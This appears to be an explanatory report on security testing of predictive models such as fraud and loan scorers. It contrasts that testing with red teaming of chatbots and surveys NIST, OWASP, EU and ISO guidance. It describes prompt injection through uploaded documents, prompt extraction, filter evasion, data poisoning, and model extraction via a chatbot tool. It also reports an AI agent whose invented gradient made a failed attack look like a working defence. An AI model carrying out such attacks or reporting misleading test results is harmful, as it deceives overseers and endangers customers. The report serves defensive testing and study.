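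Both tools therefore need a reply whose content they can grade. The fraud scorer takes three numbers and returns one. A tester could write code to connect it to PyRIT, but PyRIT's built-in disguises and graders would be of no use on numbers, and the tester would still need an attack such as PGD.

### Can AI agents run the tests?

Someone who doesn't know how to choose a step size or train a shadow model might use an AI agent that writes and runs its own code. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, tested this on models that diagnose breast cancer from measurements or predict deaths in intensive care. Each agent received a trained model, patient data and a written specification, then had up to 40 turns to write all the code, run four checks and combine the results into one score.

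The checks were:

- an FGSM attack that used a surrogate for the gradients
- membership inference with four shadow models
- a walk towards the decision boundary from 50 starting points
- a measure of how well the predicted probabilities matched real outcomes

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs correctly, at less than a dollar a run. The older GPT-4o completed 11. In its failed runs, it stopped before writing the report, added up the weighted score wrongly or submitted an empty file.

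This is good evidence that agents can follow a test plan for tabular models, but not that they can find weaknesses, because a run succeeded if its score matched the reference answer. The plan was also fairly weak, since a single-step attack on a surrogate can miss a great deal even when an agent performs it perfectly. The combined score can also obscure a failure on one check. If the four checks counted equally, a model with full marks on three and zero on evasion would still score 75 out of 100. Eniolade uses unequal weights, which come from a companion paper that hasn't been peer reviewed yet.

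Agents can also run privacy and extraction attacks. In *AttackPilot*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave a GPT-4o agent black-box access to 20 image-classification services they had built. The agent completed every attack that applied, averaging 63 cents and about 17 minutes per run. Its membership inference was correct 82.2% of the time, compared with 83.2% for a human expert. Its copied models were 52.0% accurate on average, compared with 49.2% for the expert's.

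Wu and colleagues gave the agent working attack scripts, candidate data sets and step-by-step guidance, so it mainly had to choose among them and set the parameters. A general-purpose agent with the same scripts and data completed only 26.3% of its runs. The human expert used a standard tool's default settings without tuning them for each service. The comparison shows that the agent could replace a routine assessment, but a determined expert would probably have done better.

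### Can agents design new attacks?

Breaking an unfamiliar defence is harder, because the agent has to work out why the standard attacks fail. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 75 defences for image classifiers. Of these, 24 were published defences rewritten as clean, simple exercises for a self-study course, and the other 51 were real research code. An attack succeeded if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half its original level.

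| Agent | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Scores on the exercises were a poor predictor of success against real defences. Opus 4 did hardly better than Sonnet 3.5 on the exercises but broke more than twice as many real defences.

An earlier version of the study, from March 2025, recorded where the agents got stuck. They worked through four stages: running the defended model, obtaining a gradient, attacking with FGSM and then attacking with PGD. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 31 of the 51 real defences to run, obtained a gradient for 22, made FGSM work on 13 and broke 11. It failed most often at the first stage, because of ordinary software problems. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions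 that did not exist in it.

The later failures are more worrying for a tester. In nine cases, Sonnet 3.7 had a gradient that didn't lead to a working attack. In one of them, it had replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented one that added up the pixels. The attack then ran without an error and failed. A tester who looked only at the final accuracy would have concluded that the defence worked.

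Newer agents are better programmers and would probably get past more of the software problems. But nobody appears to have published a rerun with current models, so it is unclear how much better they have become at recognising a useless gradient. Some of the defences also have published attacks that an agent might have seen in training. This seems to have mattered little in 2025, because giving the agents the attack paper didn't noticeably raise their success rate.

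Results from other tasks are mixed. *AIRTBench* (Landers, 2025) tested agents on 70 security puzzles with known solutions. On average, they solved 49% of the prompt-injection puzzles, but even the best agent solved fewer than 26% of the model-inversion puzzles. In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, though the researchers saw no fundamentally new ideas in them. Much of the gain could come from tuning known attacks properly. If the same holds for predictive models, agents may soon be most useful for catching mistakes like the one that made the fraud scorer look 100% robust, because they can try many more step sizes and budgets than a human tester has time to check.

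## Why do tests for generative systems not cover predictive models?

Prompt-based tools such as garak and PyRIT are of little use on the fraud scorer because most of the ways it can fail don't involve prompts.

NIST's lists of attacks on predictive and generative systems overlap only partly. Vassilev and colleagues give each attack an identifier, and only five identifiers appear on both the predictive list, which has 15, and the generative list, which has 13.

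| Where the attack appears | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Both lists (5) | Data poisoning, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning, membership inference, model poisoning through suppliers |
| Predictive list only (10) | Evasion, black-box evasion, model extraction, data reconstruction, property inference, energy-latency attacks, clean-label poisoning, clean-label backdoors, model poisoning against availability, model poisoning against integrity |
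| Generative list only (8) | Prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, misaligned outputs, prompt extraction, data extraction, attacks on training data, leaks from user interactions, compromise of connected resources |

In prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions that override the developer's. The indirect version hides them in a document or web page that the model reads while processing another user's request. Prompt extraction means getting a model to output the developer's hidden instructions. The generative list also includes misuse, an attacker goal missing from the predictive list, in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions to obtain harmful output. The fraud scorer can only return a probability, so it has no such output to restrict.

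The lists make the two kinds of system look more separate than they are. Model extraction appears only on the predictive list, yet elsewhere in the same report Vassilev and colleagues say that it applies to generative systems too. They cite work in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used queries to recover one layer of commercial language models. Energy-latency attacks also have a generative counterpart, because an injected prompt can make a model carry out a slow task before it answers. Evasion looks separate partly because of how attacks are named. OWASP's *Threats through use*, a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, notes that a crafted prompt also fools a model through its input, but that people usually call this prompt injection.

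An attack that applies to both predictive and generative models may need a different test for each. To test a credit model for membership inference, a tester tries to determine whether a particular row was in the training table. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a language model's training data has no clear boundaries, because similar or identical text can appear in many places. A backdoor in a classifier makes it output a chosen class, which is easy to check, whereas a backdoor trigger in a language model might make it comply with every request it would normally refuse.

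### How the tests differ

Suppose the bank also runs a support chatbot, a language model that can look up a customer's account and read documents the customer uploads. According to Vassilev and colleagues, many attacks on such systems work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. If a customer uploads a bank statement containing a hidden command, the chatbot may obey it. The fraud scorer takes no instructions. It uses only payment size, account age and new payees, so a command that a thief types into the payment reference never reaches it.

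The tests also need different limits on the attacker. Changing a £200 theft into a £5 purchase would get it past the scorer, but this is not an attack, because the new payment really is harmless. The tester therefore has to limit the change or require that the thief still profits. Rando and colleagues make the same point about images, where replacing a cat with a dog does not show that the classifier can be fooled. The chatbot, by contrast, must never reveal another customer's balance, however the request is worded. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that threat models for language models therefore do not limit how far the altered input can be from the original.

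Tests for prompt injection and evasion start differently. OWASP's *AI security testing* gives a separate procedure for each kind of attack. For prompt injection, the tester collects known attack prompts, adapts them to the system and pairs each with a way to detect success. For example, if a prompt asks for someone's phone number, the tester searches the reply for digits. For evasion, the tester first decides which inputs an attacker could feasibly produce and how far they may differ from normal ones, then searches within those limits.

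OWASP illustrates the evasion procedure with a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester first attacks the model through its outputs and finds no attack that is both feasible and harmful. The tester then trains a surrogate on a database of horse photographs, attacks it with PGD, and finds an altered image that causes an unacceptable error in the real model. A list of ready-made attacks would probably have missed this error, because the tester had to calculate the image for that task. Some attacks can be reused, such as the single string of data that got many malicious files past Cylance's detector, but a tester still has to find such a string first.

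Generative tests can have budgets too. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computing an attacker spends on breaking a language model's restrictions. Every attack may succeed against two models within the allowed number of queries, even though one takes ten times as much computing to break. This budget limits the attacker's effort but not how much a thief may change a payment, so someone testing a fraud scorer needs to limit that too.

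It is harder to tell whether an attack worked on the chatbot than on the scorer. The tester of the scorer knows that a payment is fraudulent and can see whether it is blocked, but must first judge which changes a thief could make. For the chatbot, someone has to judge whether each reply is harmful, and testers often give this job to another language model. Rando and colleagues warn that these models are less reliable judges than people, that many classify any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, and that an attacker may be able to fool them too.

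Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are really harmful. A judge that catches 90% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others will report

0.90 × 20 + 0.05 × 980 = 67

Only 18 of these 67 replies are harmful, so the measured success rate is 6.7% when the true rate is 2%. A better judge would fix this error, but it would not help test the scorer.

Prompt tests also tend to examine a model at one point in time. The fraud scorer changes when the bank retrains it on recent payments, some of which may come from a fraudster. To test for poisoning, the bank has to add suspicious records to the training data, retrain the model and compare the results. Chatbots can have the same weakness if they learn from users. Vassilev and colleagues describe Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that updated itself from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down.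 A bank whose chatbot learns from customers would therefore need to test both the chatbot and the fraud scorer for poisoning.

Finally, an automated scorer can do harm through many decisions that each look ordinary. If the bank scores a million honest payments a day and poisoning raises the share blocked from 0.5% to 0.7%, the scorer blocks 2,000 more of them every day. No single blocked payment would look like an attack, so the tester has to measure the share of honest payments blocked over a large sample. A chatbot can also harm many people, but a customer reads each reply and may complain.

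### One set of prompts, two systems

Suppose a tester sends the same set of prompts to both of the bank's systems.

| Prompt | What it may find in the chatbot | What it finds in the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the developer's hidden instructions | The chatbot reveals them | Nothing, because there are none |
| Ask for another customer's balance | The chatbot leaks private data | Nothing, because the scorer can't look up accounts |
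| Hide a command in an uploaded statement | The chatbot obeys it | Nothing, because the scorer reads no documents |
| Encode or translate a request that the chatbot refused | The chatbot complies | Nothing, because the scorer doesn't read text |
| Send a very long message | The chatbot slows down or fails | Possibly a software bug, if the surrounding program doesn't check its input |

Only the test in the last row could find a fault in the scorer, and that fault would be in the program around the model. If the scorer's software rejects all 1,000 prompts, someone could carelessly report that every attack failed, even though the bank would have learned nothing about the failures in the next table.

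| Failure of the fraud scorer | What the tester has to do to find it |
|---|---|
| A thief cuts a payment to £116 and it gets through | Search the changes that a thief could make |
| Four answers reveal all the weights | Send chosen numbers and solve for the weights |
| If the bank adds a feature for the word "tuition" in the reference, that word hides a fraud | Examine the training data and try possible triggers |
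| A fraudster's payments shift the decision boundary | Add such payments and retrain the model |
| A larger scorer leaks who was in its training data | Train shadow models and compare their answers |

No number of prompts can reveal any of these failures. A thorough test of the scorer also wouldn't show whether the chatbot leaks balances.

### The case for testing everything together

Someone could accept all this and still argue that the bank should test both types of model in a single programme. An attacker looks for the easiest way into the bank, and both systems may run on the same servers, use the same software packages and rely on the same suppliers. Someone who steals an administrator's password could alter either system. Vassilev and colleagues write that the ways of reducing poisoning largely overlap for predictive and generative models, and they point to studies suggesting that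 organisations should secure data, models, software, networks and storage as a whole.

Experience with generative products supports this. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which plays the part of an attacker. They warn that a test that leaves out the non-generative parts of a system, such as input filters and databases, will probably miss important weaknesses. They also found that simple attacks often work as well as gradient-based ones, or better. In one operation, they got an image-reading model to help with illegal activity by putting the instructions on a picture. Similarly, a tester who has never trained a surrogate might find that a smaller payment gets past the fraud scorer. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) goes further, treating AI red teaming as a specialised form of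 ordinary cyber red teaming.

The boundary between the two kinds of model is also becoming less clear. Many chatbots rely on filters that classify each message as safe or harmful, and these filters are predictive models. OWASP notes that rewording a prompt until it gets past such a filter is essentially an evasion test. Vassilev and colleagues add that a filter based on a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. A good chatbot test therefore already includes some evasion testing, but it covers only a filter that reads text, so the result can't be applied to a model that classifies payments.

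Some organisations use language models as classifiers. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) attacked language models that classify network traffic, using numerical perturbation budgets. After excluding the weakest classifiers, the researchers found the language models more vulnerable than the average of the conventional models on all five data sets. On one data set, with a budget of 0.01, attacks succeeded 52 times as often against the language models. The ratio is so large partly because attacks on the conventional models succeeded at most 1.9% of the time on average (one 52nd of the 100% maximum). On another data set, one conventional model, LightGBM, was more vulnerable than the language models at every budget.

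If the bank replaced its scorer with such a language model, it would need both kinds of test, because a thief could alter the numbers in the payment and, if the model read the payment reference, add an instruction there. This is a strong argument for a joint team, but it also means that testing with prompts alone would leave part of a language model untested.

Agents are the strongest reason for the testers to work together. Suppose the bank lets its chatbot call the fraud scorer so customers can ask whether a planned payment is likely to go through. If the chatbot replies with the probability of fraud, a fraudster can ask about four suitable payments and calculate the scorer's weights from the replies. Rounding the probabilities to whole percentages would not prevent this, because the earlier copy made from rounded probabilities was almost exact.

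Testers working separately could easily miss this attack. The prompt tester would see four helpful, harmless replies. The scorer's tester might assume that outsiders could learn about the model only by making real payments, which cost money and attract attention. OWASP recommends testing an agent's tools separately from its language model, by sending requests directly to the system that controls access to them. At the bank, this would show whether the scorer returns more detail than the chatbot needs and whether anything limits the number of questions. The bank would still need an extraction test to measure how much a fraudster could learn from the answers.

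Two programmes also take more work than one. Suppose each takes 60 days, with 20 spent on listing systems, checking suppliers and writing reports, and 40 on the attacks. If the bank does the common work once, the total falls from 120 days to 100. Dropping the attacks on the scorer would save another 40 days but leave the scorer untested.

### What can the two tests share?

OWASP uses the same general process for testing generative and predictive systems, from setting objectives and identifying threats to running attacks, ranking the risks and retesting after repairs. Its *AI Testing Guide* puts tests for membership inference and model inversion in the same collection as a test of goal alignment. One programme can contain both kinds of test, as long as neither replaces the other.

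| Part of the work | Can the bank share it? |
|---|---|
| List of systems, owners and suppliers | Yes, and it should record which systems call one another |
| Tests of servers, passwords and software packages | Yes |
| Checks on downloaded data and models | Mostly, although the tests for backdoors differ |
| Threat model | The format, but not the attacker's aims and options |
| Attack inputs | No, except where a language model does the scoring or filtering |
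| Measure of success | No: one test needs known outcomes, the other judged replies |
| Ranking and reporting of risks | Yes, if the report gives each system's results separately |
| Retesting | The schedule, but not the attacks |

Some tools can test both generative and predictive systems. OWASP lists Armory among the tools for predictive models and says it can test for direct prompt injection as well as evasion and poisoning. Testers may not use everything a tool offers, so they have to report which attacks they ran on which system.

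Staff are harder to share. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security* says that many successful AI red teamers are artists and writers, because skill with language helps them manipulate a model. Rando and colleagues observed in 2025 that people still found stronger attacks on language models than automated methods did, while automated attacks were better against image classifiers. Testing a fraud scorer requires someone who can run automated attacks and someone who knows what fraudsters can change. The people who test the bank's chatbot may be able to do this, but the bank can't assume so.

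### Where does the testing effort go?

Little public evidence shows how organisations divide their security budgets between predictive and generative systems. A World Economic Forum survey cited by Cisco found that only 37% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, but that figure does not separate the two kinds. In *PredictiveAI Security* (2025), Diana Kelley, the security chief of an AI-security company, argues that generative AI has overshadowed predictive models, although large organisations run thousands of them. She gives no figures for how much testing either kind receives.

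Microsoft's red team is a clearer example of the shift. The team started in 2018 and at first concentrated on ordinary security flaws and on evasion attacks against conventional models. By October 2024, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, it had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 generative products. These figures show that the team's work on generative systems grew, but not how much testing Microsoft's predictive models still received from this team or others.

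Studies of red teaming suggest that its focus is narrow even within generative AI. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), five practitioners said that testing generative models emphasises finding harmful content in advance, which is not always a priority for other systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises current practice for concentrating on flaws in individual generative models and overlooking the wider systems around them. *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, a research summary by the security vendor Adversa AI, reports that 93 of 99 AI red-teaming studies tested only direct prompts and that 1% examined training data. If those proportions are right, many tests of generative models would miss poisoning even in chatbots.

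Guidance covers the two kinds of model more evenly. The 2025 edition of the NIST report expanded the generative section but also updated the predictive one. OWASP lists threats and tools for each kind, and NIST plans separate security controls for predictive models, generative models and agents. New practical material focuses more on generative systems. Cunningham and Dotter say that the recent work on MITRE's catalogue also produced ready-made attack exercises for defenders, the first of which included prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. Five of the contributors were banks, which presumably also have predictive fraud models to test.

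## How should an organisation test a predictive model, and what must it show?

Planning starts with a list of the organisation's models, because it can't test a model it has forgotten about. For each model, the list records the decision it drives, where its data come from, who can access it, who supplied it and when it last changed. A scoring model inside a bought fraud-screening service is easier to overlook than a chatbot and may be missing from the list. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, a voluntary guide to AI-related security risks, urges organisations to keep an inventory of models, data sets and interfaces and to include evasion and poisoning in their risk assessments, according to National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026).

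The work then goes in this order:

1. Write a threat model for each system.
2. Rank the attacks by how easily the attacker could carry them out and what they would gain.
3. Set the attacker's budget in money, time and access.
4. Attack the whole system, including the checks around the model.
5. Record the settings and every result.
6. Fix the failures and test again.

Suppose, for example, that a lender uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will default. Applicants state their income and the amount, purpose and term of the loan, and a credit bureau supplies the model's other inputs. The lender approves anyone with an estimate below 10%. Brokers apply on behalf of clients through a website that shows them the estimate as a whole-number percentage. Once a year, the lender retrains the model on past loans.

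The attacker is a dishonest broker who wants loans for people who won't repay them. The broker can forge payslips and submit 1,000 applications a month, but can't see inside the model or alter credit-bureau records. The lender would need a separate threat model for attacks by its own employees.

### Ranking the attacks

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, describe a largely automated way to rank attacks for an owner who knows the system but not the research. The owner fills in a questionnaire about the system, the access that one chosen attacker has, and the harm that different failures would do. The answers on access and harm become numbers from 0 to 1. FRAME multiplies together the access answers that matter for an attack, takes the logarithm and rescales it, so that the easiest attack on the system gets 1 and the hardest gets 0. For an attack through digital inputs alone, the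 risk is then

risk = 10 × feasibility × success rate × impact

The success rate comes from a database of published attacks, with most weight on those closest to the owner's system. The table uses invented numbers to apply the method to the broker. The rescaling also includes a white-box attack, but the table omits it because the broker can't carry it out and its feasibility is therefore 0.

| Attack | Product of access answers | Feasibility after rescaling | Success rate | Impact | Risk |
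|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Extraction | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Poisoning | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Membership inference | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

These risks depend on a small constant that FRAME adds to every product before taking the logarithm, because an impossible attack has a product of zero, which has no logarithm. The table uses 0.001. With 0.000001, poisoning scores 3.7 and extraction 3.5, which reverses their order. The printed formula for impact also seems to contain an error, because it makes the risk fall as the harm grows, while the text describes the opposite. The table avoids this problem by giving each attack a single figure for harm.

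If the lender showed brokers only "approved" or "refused", FRAME would set the risk of every attack that needs a score to zero. Attacks that need only the decision would remain.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems, among them an email malware filter and a model that ranks product reviews for an online shop. Developers and researchers who worked with each system filled in the questionnaire, then said whether they agreed with FRAME's top five attacks. Three experts in adversarial machine learning discussed each ranking and scored it, with an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy. For the review model, FRAME ranked evasion by repeated resubmission first, with a risk of 6.0, and extraction fifth, with a risk of 2.7.

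Nobody attacked the six systems to check whether FRAME's rankings were right. The experts could see FRAME's answers when they marked it, and they had no rival ranking to compare. Their marks show that informed people find the lists sensible, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. There are also reasons to be cautious about the success rates. A language model extracted them from papers, with an average accuracy of 0.8 in a check of 50 records. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications, so a lender may find few close matches. Laboratory success rates can also be far too high, as the road-sign experiments showed.

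FRAME can overstate the benefit of a defence. In a demonstration, Shapira and colleagues assumed that adversarial training had cut an attack's success rate to 30%. They multiplied the original risk score of 5.98 by 0.3 to get 1.8, but that score already included the attack's success rate before the defence. If that rate had been 60%, replacing it with 30% would have halved the risk score to 3.0.

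FRAME's risk scores also can't be compared between systems, because the easiest attack on a system gets a feasibility of 1 however well protected it is. Shapira and colleagues suggest merging the lists for several models into one, which could send testers to a well-defended model first. FRAME is more useful for deciding which attack on a given model to test first, but a low rank is a poor reason to skip a test.

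### A budget in pounds

The broker's costs give the lender a way to set a limit. If each attempt costs c, a success brings in G and attempts succeed with probability p, the attack loses money on average when

p < c / G

If a forged payslip costs £100 and secures a £5,000 loan that is never repaid, the limit is 2%. If the payslip costs only £20, the limit falls to 0.4%.

This calculation assumes that the broker can't tell in advance which applications will succeed. At a success rate of 1%, 1,000 applications cost £100,000 and bring in £50,000. A broker with an accurate copy of the whole system could submit only the ten that will succeed, spending £1,000 to collect the same £50,000. A copy of the model alone would help less, because it can't predict whether a payslip check will detect the forgery.

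Poisoning also costs the broker money, because the lender labels a loan good only after the borrower repays it. At £80 of interest each, 200 small loans would cost £16,000, besides the money tied up in them.

### Four tests of the loan model

The pass criteria below are examples and don't come from any law or standard. A lender would set its own based on its losses and its customers' exposure.

| Attack | Test | Measure | Illustrative pass criterion |
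|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alter 300 bad applications that the lender now refuses, at a cost of up to £100 each | Number approved | No more than 1 |
| Poisoning | Retrain five times with 200 planted loans and five times without | Average rise in approvals among the bad applicants the attack aims to help | No more than 1 percentage point |
| Extraction | Train a copy on 1,000 answers from the brokers' website | Fidelity near the approval threshold, against a copy trained without those answers | No more than 5 percentage points higher |
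| Membership inference | Run LiRA with 256 shadow models | True-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the AUC for each borrower | No more than 1%, and no borrower above 0.8 |

The 300 applications in the evasion test come from past loans that ended in fraud or default and that the current system would refuse. The tester may change the stated income, amount, purpose and term, but the monthly instalment must match them. The loan must stay at 80% or more of its original size, because a much smaller one might really be safe.

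The tester uses full access to the model to find the most effective changes to an application, then submits the altered applications to a separate copy of the whole system, including the payslip check. The report should give the results for both the model alone and the whole system. If the model approves 60 altered applications and the payslip check stops 59 of them, the lender passes, but the payslip check provides nearly all its protection.

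The poisoning test compares several runs because retraining gives a slightly different model each time. The tester designs the planted loans to help one kind of applicant, such as people who give an unusual purpose for the loan, so the effect may not show up in overall accuracy.

Fidelity must be compared with a baseline, because if the lender approves 80% of applicants, a "copy" that approves everyone agrees with the original 80% of the time. To see what the broker gained from the queries, the tester should measure fidelity near the threshold and compare it with that of a copy made without the lender's answers. A simple logistic model will probably fail this test, because an attacker who sees the percentages can copy it with only one more answer than the model has features. The lender can then hide the percentages, which makes copying slower, or accept that the broker may have a copy and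 rely on the evasion test, where the tester had the real model.

The membership test needs at least 10,000 people who weren't in the training data, so that a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to about ten false positives. The second half of the criterion is needed because a few borrowers can be at high risk even when the average risk is low.

Before trusting a pass, the tester should check that the attack succeeds without the £100 limit or against a deliberately weak model.

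The record should let another tester repeat the work, so it needs the versions of the model and the surrounding software, the training data, the threshold, the attacker's access and budget, the attack's code and settings, and every attempt, including those that crashed. After a fix, the tester uses new loan applications and an attack adapted to the fix, since the developers may have corrected only the cases they saw. The tester also needs to recheck accuracy on ordinary applications, because a model that rejects every applicant would stop every attack without being useful to the lender.

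### What does a pass prove?

If each independent trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 trials, this chance drops to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If 300 random trials produce no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. With no failures in n trials, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%, which is why the evasion criterion allows only one.

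An attacker searches for a change that works rather than picking one at random. If one in 10,000 of the changes a broker could make leads to approval, a tester who tries 300 random changes has a 97% chance of finding none of them. A broker with a copy of the model could try 100,000 changes without submitting anything, and would almost certainly find one that works on the copy.

In the evasion test above, the tester draws applications at random but searches for the best change to each one. If the attack fails on all 300, then this attack, with this budget, works on fewer than 1% of similar applications. A better attack might work on most of them, and testing more applications with the same attack would not reveal that. The 300 must also be separate cases, since testing 300 versions of one application shows little about other applicants.

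Testers can't calculate the chance that a better attack exists. They can only report how hard they looked, including the hours spent, the methods tried and the access they had. For a small model, a verifier can sometimes prove that no change within the budget succeeds, but the proof covers only that model and the changes the tester specified.

### When does a result go stale?

A test result describes one version of a system. NIST's January 2026 outline of controls for predictive models, prepared for a workshop, proposes scanning for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that depend on risk. It also warns that minor configuration changes can alter a model's behaviour significantly. For the loan model, that leads to roughly these rules:

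| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| The lender retrains the model | All four |
| A supplier updates the model | All four |
| The lender moves the approval threshold | All except membership inference |
| The website shows more detail | Extraction and membership inference |
| The lender changes its payslip check | Evasion, on the whole system |
| Researchers publish a stronger attack | Any test that relied on a weaker one |

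A supplier may update a hosted model without telling its customers, so the contract should require notice. The lender can also send the same 50 made-up applications every day and compare the answers. A different answer shows that something has changed, but an update could leave all 50 answers the same.

If a lender retrains its model every month and the full set of tests takes six weeks, the results always apply to an old version. The lender could run a short evasion test on each new version before using it, and run the full set every quarter. Comparing the results from several quarters would show how much they vary between versions.

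### NIST's overlay for predictive models

The January outline is part of a project to adapt SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls, to AI. Each adaptation is called an overlay. The outline covers two use cases, predictive maintenance and screening job applicants, each with models on the organisation's own computers and models hosted by a supplier. According to Abaya, an earlier plan had four use cases, including credit underwriting, which would have been the closest example for a lender.

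The outline gives draft text for 11 controls and lists nearly 50 more for possible inclusion. It links each of the 11 to attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. Several bear directly on the loan model:

- Least privilege gives each person, program and training pipeline only the access it needs.
- Threat modelling and vulnerability analysis continue from development to deployment, whether the lender or a supplier builds the model.
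- Quality metrics can include resilience to known attacks, and the organisation isn't expected to deploy a model that misses its own targets.
- Controls against exfiltration aim to stop outsiders from learning about the model or its training data through ordinary use.
- Real-time monitoring looks for attempts at poisoning, evasion and extraction.

The longer list includes penetration testing, input validation, differential privacy and records of where components came from. The outline sets no numerical targets, so a lender that follows it still has to write its own pass criteria, like those above. It also assumes the organisation already has NIST's standard controls for moderate-impact systems.

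The overlay is unfinished. NIST planned to publish a draft for public comment by the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year (April to June) and to complete the whole series in 2027 if resources allow. The project's page, last updated on 20 October 2026, lists nothing on predictive models later than the January outline. In that update, NIST confirmed that the project's name had changed from COSAiS to COSIS, but it left earlier documents unchanged.

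NIST doesn't require anyone to use the overlays. They have separate volumes for predictive models, generative models and agents, which an organisation can combine. The Cyber AI Profile covers predictive and generative systems together, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act is a legal duty. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. As the European Commission's *Article 15* sets out, the technical measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

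- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which corrupts pre-trained components
- adversarial examples, or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The first four cover much of what the loan tests measure, since extraction and membership inference both threaten confidentiality. The article doesn't distinguish predictive from generative systems, and it defines evasion as inputs designed to make a model err, which could also cover a crafted prompt. Because the article doesn't set a success rate or number of trials, a provider has to justify its own criteria. A dated record of tests against a stated threat model would be useful evidence.

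The duty applies only to high-risk systems. These include stand-alone systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education, law enforcement and credit assessment. The loan model falls under Annex III when it scores individuals, but the bank's fraud scorer probably does not, because the Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. High-risk systems also include AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery.

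The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed that date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. It also postponed the duty for systems built into products, to 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment also clarifies a grace period in Article 111(2), so a lender with an older model needs to check whether and when the duty applies to it.

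### OWASP, ETSI and ISO

OWASP's voluntary *AI Testing Guide* covers both predictive and generative systems, so a lender can pick out the tests for evasion, poisoning and privacy. The lender still has to choose attack budgets and pass criteria for its own model.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published its baseline security standard for AI, EN 304 223, on 15 January 2026. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026), it sets out 13 principles across five phases, from secure design to end of life, and covers AI that relies on deep neural networks, including generative AI. Many loan models are logistic regressions or tree ensembles, which seem to fall outside that scope even though attackers can evade and copy them. The standard treats predictive and generative systems together, but ETSI plans a separate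 technical report on applying the standard's principles to generative AI, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*.

The international standard ISO/IEC 27090 came out in October 2026 after four years of work. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard gives guidance on at least a dozen threats, with about a page on the consequences, detection and mitigation of each. It lists evasion, poisoning, membership inference and model theft alongside prompt injection rather than grouping threats by type of system. ISO27001security criticises the standard for largely disregarding insiders, which matters to a lender whose own staff can edit training data.

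The number of such documents is itself a problem because they define basic terms differently. GlobeNewswire's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) reports that OWASP, NIST and several other bodies formed a group called MOSAIC in April 2026 to coordinate their guidance. Its first tasks include agreeing on common definitions of safety, security and risk. Until it has done so, a lender that asks a supplier for a "robust" model should state in the contract which attacks, attack budget and measure of robustness it means.
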